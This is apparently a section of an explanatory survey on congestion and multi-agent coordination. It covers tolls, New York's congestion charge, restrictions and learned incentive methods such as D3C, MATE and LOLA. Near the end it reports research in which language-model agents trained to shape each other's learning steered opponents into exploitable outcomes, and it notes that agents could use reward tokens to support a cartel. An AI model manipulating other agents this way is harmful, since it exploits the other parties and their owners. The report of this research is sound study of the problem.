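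This scenario is hypothetical. Darius and colleagues support parts of it with evidence that trading programs can already read news, place orders and adapt their strategies. They also cite a study that found herding among energy traders during oil-price swings and crises. Neither shows language-model agents producing such a bubble. The incentives also differ from those on the two roads, because an early buyer can profit from the crowd by selling before the crash, while a driver only loses by being in a crowd.

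A 2025 survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues covers a wider range of multi-agent risks and sorts the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The two-road jam is miscoordination, and free-riding on a public good is conflict. These categories help researchers choose which tests to run, but they don't measure how often each failure occurs.

The laboratory games show that copies of a current model can waste capacity even when each gives a plausible reason for its choice. Whether deployed agents do the same depends partly on how much their prompts differ. They work for different users at different times, which may spread out their choices. But nearly all of the commuting agents joined the same jam, even though they had different travel histories and the prompts described some as more impatient than others.

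Deployed agents may also have options that the games excluded. They could see a queue forming, try again later or hand the decision to a person. But companies may change a model or a message without testing how thousands of copies will respond together. Results can also shift without a deliberate change. When GPT-6 Luna agents were given the same prompt on different dates, between 27 and 52 per cent chose the recovered server before they had evidence that it worked. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor forecasts for a particular product, and a company would need to test groups of its own agents with the messages and capacity limits they will face.

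## Ways to reduce the loss: tolls, restrictions and changed rewards

A regulator or designer can reduce a collective loss by changing the price of an action, the actions available, the agents' rewards or the way agents respond to one another. Cities mostly rely on prices and restrictions. Designers of learning programs have more freedom because they choose the programs' rewards and learning rules.

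### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

One more driver on a road with load *x* and travel time *c*(*x*) delays the others by a total of *x* · *c*′(*x*). A marginal-cost toll charges the driver for that delay:

toll = *x* · *c*′(*x*), converted into money.

Drivers then switch roads until their own travel time plus the delay they cause others is the same on every road in use. At that point, moving a driver from one road to another no longer reduces total travel time.

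On Pigou's narrow road, the trip takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of drivers use it, and the toll is worth another *x* hours. When half the drivers use the road, the trip takes 30 minutes and the toll is worth 30 more, which equals the hour on the wide road. The toll therefore moves half the traffic to the wide road, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45.

Yet the toll alone leaves no driver better off. Drivers on the wide road still need an hour, and the others save half an hour of driving but pay a toll they dislike just as much. The whole gain is in the revenue, which is worth 15 minutes to each driver if the city divides it equally among all of them. The refund must not depend on the route, because refunding only those who paid would cancel the toll.

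On other networks, drivers can gain or lose before they get any toll money back. The table shows the effect of the best toll on Pigou's roads, Braess's network with 4,000 drivers, and the motorway and old road between two towns. It counts the toll as minutes.

| Network | Cost per driver, no toll | With toll, before refund | After an equal refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braess's network, toll of 22.5 minutes on the link | 80 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
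| Pigou's roads, toll of 30 minutes on the narrow road | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Two towns, toll of 5 minutes on the motorway | 35 | 36.7 | 34.3 |

In the example of the two towns, the toll pushes drivers onto the old road and slows traffic there, so everyone is worse off until the revenue comes back to them. People who oppose a toll because they don't trust the government to spend the money well may therefore be right about their own interests.

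The burden also depends on how much people value their time. Suppose the toll on Pigou's narrow road is $10. A consultant who values an hour at $40 pays $10 to save $20 worth of time. A cleaner who values an hour at $10 takes the wide road and is no worse off than before the toll. If the wide road slowed down as traffic moved to it, the cleaner would be worse off and the consultant could still gain.

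### A toll that changes with the time of day

In the Vickrey bottleneck example, being early cost $6 an hour and being late cost $24 an hour. Each of the 6,000 commuters had a total cost of $9.60. A toll can replace the queue if it starts at zero at 7:24, rises by $6 an hour to $9.60 at 9:00, and falls by $24 an hour to zero at 9:24.

A commuter who crosses at 8:12 is then 48 minutes early, which costs $4.80, and pays a toll of $4.80. One who crosses at 9:00 is on time and pays a toll of $9.60. Before any refund, each commuter still bears $9.60 whatever time they cross, so nobody has a reason to crowd into the most convenient minutes, and the bridge runs at full capacity without a queue. The toll raises $28,800, which equals the value of the time commuters used to waste in the queue and is enough to return $4.80 to each of them.

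To set the toll, the authority needs to know the bridge's capacity, the number of commuters, and how much they dislike arriving early or late. It doesn't need to know how much they dislike queueing, because the toll doesn't depend on that. A toll that rises and falls at half the right rate halves the queue, so the authority can start low and adjust. However, a toll schedule set in advance can't respond to an accident that halves the bridge's capacity.

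A flat charge would not remove this queue, because it adds the same amount to the cost of travelling at every departure time. It reduces congestion only if some people stop making the trip.

### New York's charge

On 5 January 2025, New York became the first American city to charge drivers for entering its centre. Under the rules described in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), car drivers pay $9 once a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and from 9 am to 9 pm at weekends. The night rate is 75 per cent lower. The charge is $14.40 to $21.60 for lorries and buses, $0.75 per trip for taxi passengers and $1.50 per trip for ride-hailing passengers. Low-income residents pay half price after their first ten trips in a month. The charge for cars will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

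This is only loosely a marginal-cost toll. A driver pays the same at 5:30 a.m. as at 5:30 p.m., and the same for parking all day as for circling the streets. In *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (2025), Ostrovsky and Yang explain why an exact toll is impractical. The delay a car causes varies with the street, the hour, the weather and nearby accidents, so the authority would have to calculate a huge number of prices and track every car. State law also forbids charging passenger cars more than once a day.

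Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to estimate the effect of the charge. They compared New York with a combination of Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore to allow for changes that affected all large cities. They first estimated, from two months of data, that speeds in the zone rose by 15 per cent. The revised version of the paper, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), puts the increase at 11 per cent.

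Traffic outside New York's zone mostly sped up, although drivers going round the zone could have made it worse, as Cook and colleagues report happened on some roads in Milan. In the first two months, speeds rose by 16 per cent on roads where at least 80 per cent of the cars had been heading for the zone, and by 4 per cent where fewer than 20 per cent had. Speeds within the Bronx fell by 2.5 per cent at first, but *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, a set of draft slides by Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues with data up to June 2025, reports increases in all the areas examined, including the Bronx.

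How much removing a car raises speeds depends on how full the road is. Traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, because the bridge had been operating at a density where a few cars make a large difference.

amNewYork's *Congestion pricing* reports that the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the scheme, counted 11 per cent fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, or about 73,000 fewer a day. Weekday car speeds rose by only 4 per cent inside the zone, but by 23 per cent on the crossings into Manhattan. The 4 per cent rise may be smaller than Cook and colleagues' estimate of 11 per cent partly because the MTA compares one year with another, while they compare New York with other cities. If traffic was getting worse everywhere, as Vital City's *Congestion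 Pricing, One Year In* argues it was in most American cities, comparing years understates the scheme's effect.

The MTA also reported 22 per cent less air pollution in the zone, but Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality. They had only 22 outdoor sensors there and could have missed a small improvement. Even so, attributing the reported drop to the toll would require better evidence.

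### Who gained and who paid

The draft slides also estimate how much private car drivers gained or lost per day, valuing an hour of travel at $40 and leaving out any benefit from the revenue.

| | Trips that pay the toll | Trips that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Time saved per day | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Average saving per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
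| Total gain or loss | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

The average driver who pays the toll spends almost $8 to save less than three minutes, which is worthwhile only for someone who values an hour at more than $169. Most of the benefit goes to drivers elsewhere in the region who pay nothing and probably don't notice it. This differs from Pigou's example, where the only gain came from the revenue.

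An error of a few seconds per trip would change the total considerably, because it would be multiplied by 27 million trips. The total also seems to leave out people who gave up driving into the zone, because the calculation uses trips made after the toll began.

These figures allow a very rough check on the size of the toll. Drivers save about 103,000 hours a day. Dividing this by the MTA's figure of 73,000 fewer vehicles gives 84 minutes per vehicle, worth $56. The two numbers cover different periods and kinds of vehicle, so the result could be far off, but it suggests that the $9 toll is less than the value of the delay an average car causes.

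Ostrovsky and Yang object to how the scheme divides the charges among vehicles. A commuter who drives in and out pays $4.50 per trip at current rates, six times as much as a taxi passenger. A delivery van that enters before 5 am can drive round the zone all day for a quarter of the peak rate. Private cars make up only about a third of the traffic in the zone, so the toll is highest for the vehicles that contribute least to congestion.

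Ostrovsky and Yang propose keeping a daily charge for private cars and charging commercial vehicles by the trip or mile at busy times. Taxi and delivery companies already track their vehicles, so this would need little new equipment. Higher fees would reduce the value of taxi licences, so they suggest compensating the owners with fixed payments. Exempting taxis from the fees would be worse, because it would remove the reason to drive less.

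The federal government objects to the toll's effect on people with less money. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called it "a slap in the face to working-class Americans and small business owners", according to AP's *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026). His department also argues that drivers should have a free alternative route, as they do in Pigou's example. For trips into the zone, the main way to avoid the toll is by not driving, so a fair judgement depends on how good public transport is. The toll raised more than $550 million for public transport in the first year. Cook and colleagues found that trips to the zone became 8 to 9 per cent faster from neighbourhoods at every income level. This shows how the time savings were divided, but not whether people could afford the toll.

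### Whether a toll can survive

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, postponed the scheme in 2024 and cut the planned charge from $15 to $9 before it began. Duffy withdrew federal approval in February 2025, but the MTA kept charging. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled that Duffy lacked the authority to cancel the approval on his own. The New Republic's *Is Trump Flip-Flopping on Congestion Pricing?* reports that the department appealed in June.

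Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that an appeals court also rejected a claim by two suburban counties that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel. At the end of November 2026, the toll was still in force and the federal appeal was undecided, according to Streetsblog NYC's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026).

During Stockholm's seven-month trial of its congestion charge in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended. The city's voters then approved the charge, which became permanent in 2007. Cook and colleagues report that support rose from 36 per cent before the launch to 66 per cent a year later. In New York, support was 29 per cent in December 2024. Support in Stockholm may have risen because the trial let people compare the cost with a benefit they had experienced,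 although some may simply have got used to paying.

Stockholm's charge also varies through the day, which should spread traffic better than New York's long period at a flat rate. In an unpublished paper, *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, Pandit (2025) looked for people who moved their trips to avoid New York's peak rate. Pandit found a shift of 5.75 per cent at 5 am on weekdays and none at the other times when the price changes. One would expect this if few commuters can avoid a 16-hour peak period.

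### Closing roads and limiting actions

A regulator can forbid an action instead of making it expensive, as shops do with purchase limits. In *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (2023), Michael Oesterle and Guni Sharon treat the choice of restriction as an optimisation problem in which the regulator leaves payoffs unchanged and looks for a set of permitted actions, identical for everyone, whose equilibrium has the highest social welfare. To do this, the regulator must predict how agents will behave once the other actions are forbidden. They test the method on Braess's paradox and on firms that choose how much to produce.

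Closing the link in Braess's network helps only at some traffic levels. A toll on the link equivalent to 22.5 minutes works better across different traffic levels, as these average travel times show.

| Drivers | Link open | Link closed | Link open with toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 minutes | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 4,000 | 80 minutes | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |
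| 6,000 | 90 minutes | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |

With 2,000 drivers, everyone pays the toll and uses the link, and with 6,000, nobody does. Each outcome is the best arrangement for that number of drivers. The same toll works as traffic changes because drivers respond to how crowded the roads are. Road closures would match it only if the regulator opened and closed the link at the right times.

A regulator who doesn't know the delays can't calculate the toll and may find it easier to try closing a road for a few weeks. A closure also needs no payment system, and rich drivers can't pay to avoid it. *RAISE the Bar* (2024), a later paper by Oesterle and colleagues, applies restrictions to traffic to improve equity as well as welfare.

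Restrictions can also help the agents at other people's expense. Suppose two firms produce a good at no cost, and its price is $120 minus the total number of units they make. In equilibrium, each makes 40 units, the price is $40 and each earns $1,600. If a regulator limits each to 30 units, which is what a cartel would choose, the price rises to $60 and each earns $1,800. A regulator who counted only the firms' payoffs would see an improvement, but buyers' gains fall from $3,200 to $1,800, so the combined gains of firms and buyers fall by $1,000.

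### Testing incentives on simulated agents

Calculating a toll or restriction by hand is impossible when thousands of agents make long series of decisions. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, proposed searching for good incentives in a simulation. An agent's reward becomes

*R_i* + Θ(*w*),

where *R_i* is its original reward and Θ is a payment or charge that depends on what the agents do and on settings *w*. The designer then repeats the following steps:

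1. Choose settings *w*, such as the toll on each road.
2. Let simulated agents learn, each for its own modified reward, until they reach an equilibrium.
3. Measure the result, for example total travel time, and subtract the cost of any payments.
4. Use the results so far to choose the next settings. Mguni and colleagues do this by Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where every trial is expensive.

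On Pigou's roads, a designer who knew nothing about marginal-cost tolls might try tolls worth 12, 30 and 48 minutes. The simulated drivers' travel times would average 50.4, 45 and 50.4 minutes, so the search would move towards the 30-minute toll.

Mguni and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best incentives in games that have a potential function, a quantity like Φ in Braess's network. They applied it to a problem with 2,000 agents and to a traffic network in part of London. The method avoids costly experiments on the public, but it requires knowing the agents' original goals or a good approximation of them. If real commuters care about reliability and the simulated ones care only about speed, the best toll in the simulation may be wrong for real traffic. When the new incentives allow several equilibria, real agents may also settle in a different one from the simulated agents.

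*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) takes a related approach, using route recommendations instead of payments. Recommendations are cheaper, but drivers can ignore them.

### Agents that share their losses

The methods described so far need a central authority. D3C, by Gemp and colleagues, instead lets learning agents adjust their own incentives. Each agent decides how to divide its loss between itself and the others. An agent might learn to reduce the sum of 90 per cent of its own loss, 30 per cent of a second agent's and 50 per cent of a third's. The shares of each agent's loss add up to 100 per cent, so dividing the losses cannot make the total look smaller than it is.

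The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why this works. If each agent passes a share *m* of its payoff to the other, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator still gets 3. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5(1 − *m*), which is less than 3 once *m* exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, cooperation is better once *m* exceeds 0.2. Sharing more than 40 per cent therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does.

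Agents don't know the right shares in advance. To guide them, Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound on the price of anarchy that covers only the small region around the agents' current behaviour. Each agent can estimate its part of that bound from its own losses, and the learning rule follows:

1. Every agent starts by counting only its own loss.
2. It makes a small random change to its shares and keeps it for a random number of training steps.
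3. If its loss has risen over that period, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them as they were before the trial.
4. A penalty discourages it from moving further from pure self-interest than it needs to.

Gemp and colleagues report that D3C improved results for every agent and for the group in several social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a network with Braess's paradox.

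The D3C paper does not claim to have solved the underlying problem. It cites a theorem that no mechanism can guarantee the best total outcome, balanced payments, voluntary participation and an equilibrium all at once. D3C guarantees only balanced payments, so an agent whose original position is good, like the upstream farmer in the first section, may have no reason to join.

Sharing can also be manipulated. Suppose agent A passes half its payoff to B, and B passes nothing back. A still does best by defecting. B now gets 2.5 for cooperating against a defector and 1.5 for defecting, so B cooperates. If A hands over half of its 5 points, both end up with 2.5, more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. But if the sharing only changes the reward B's program learns from, A keeps all 5 points and B's owner gets nothing. Companies that let their programs share rewards with a competitor's would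 need to know whether they were agreeing to share actual payoffs or only to change the rewards their programs learn from.

### Acknowledgement tokens

Phan and his colleagues developed another decentralised method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in 2022. Agents send each other tokens that count as extra reward or penalty. In one version, an agent checks whether its prospects have improved by calculating

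*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *V* is its estimate of future reward, and *s* and *s*′ are the old and new situations. The exchange has two phases, after which the agent learns from a changed reward:

1. **Request.** If *δ* is zero or more, the agent sends a token worth *x* to each neighbour.
2. **Response.** A neighbour adds *x* to its own *δ*. If the sum is zero or more, it answers with +*x*, and otherwise with −*x*.
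3. **New reward.** The agent adds the largest token it received as a request and the lowest response to its own request.

Suppose a token is worth 1 point and an agent picks an apple, also worth 1. One neighbour's prospects have fallen by 0.4, so the token more than makes up for the loss and the neighbour answers +1. Another neighbour's prospects have fallen by 2, which the token doesn't cover, so it answers −1. Only the lowest response counts, so the picker's net reward is 0 unless another agent has sent it a token. Over time, the agent learns to avoid gains that leave any neighbour much worse off.

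Phan and his colleagues tested MATE in three kinds of social dilemma, including Harvest, an apple-gathering game like Perolat's. They reported that it produced more cooperation than earlier methods in which agents reward one another. Estimates of future reward matter in such a game because a picker who strips a patch may take nothing from a neighbour today but reduce what the neighbour can collect later.

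The method depends on honest answers. An agent could punish its rivals by rejecting every request, or ignore the penalties it receives. The researchers also tested cases where agents broke the protocol or messages got lost, since real systems will have both problems. The size of the token matters too, because a very small one can't outweigh an apple and a very large one can make agents pursue tokens instead of apples. *MEDIATE* (2024), a follow-up by Altmann, Phan and others, has agents derive the token's value themselves and agree on it. Neither version protects anyone outside the exchange, so agents could just as easily use tokens to support a cartel.

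### Learning to influence other learners

Opponent shaping changes neither payoffs nor actions. Instead, a learner takes into account how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns next, as in the experiment by Foerster and colleagues that produced something like tit for tat. In their method, called LOLA, the first learner adjusts its settings *θ*₁ to raise

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + *α* · ∂*V*₂/∂*θ*₂),

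where *θ*₂ is the partner's settings, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two expected returns, and *α* is the size of the partner's learning step. The second term inside the brackets predicts that step.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, this makes cooperation even less likely. The more often the learner cooperates, the more its partner gains by defecting, and the faster the partner learns to defect.

Shaping can help when the learner and its partner meet repeatedly and remember the previous round. In the earlier example, a partner gained from cooperating only if doing so raised the learner's chance of cooperating next time by more than 0.45. Unlike an ordinary learner, a shaping learner has a reason to become that responsive, because doing so teaches the partner to cooperate.

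An agent using LOLA needs to know its partner's payoffs and how the partner learns, which a competitor would rarely reveal. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans et al., 2025) reduces the need for this information. Its agents see long histories of play, so they can observe how a partner's behaviour changes as it learns, and they learned to cooperate in several standard dilemmas.

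An agent that can influence how its partner learns can also use that influence to exploit the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained language-model agents to shape each other's learning. The agents improved joint results in games that favour coordination, but in competitive games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they steered their opponents into outcomes they could exploit. Gemp and colleagues also give an example of a bad equilibrium that opponent shaping does not fix. A designer who wants cooperation would therefore have to control how all the agents learn, or at least check what happens when a shaping agent meets an ordinary one.
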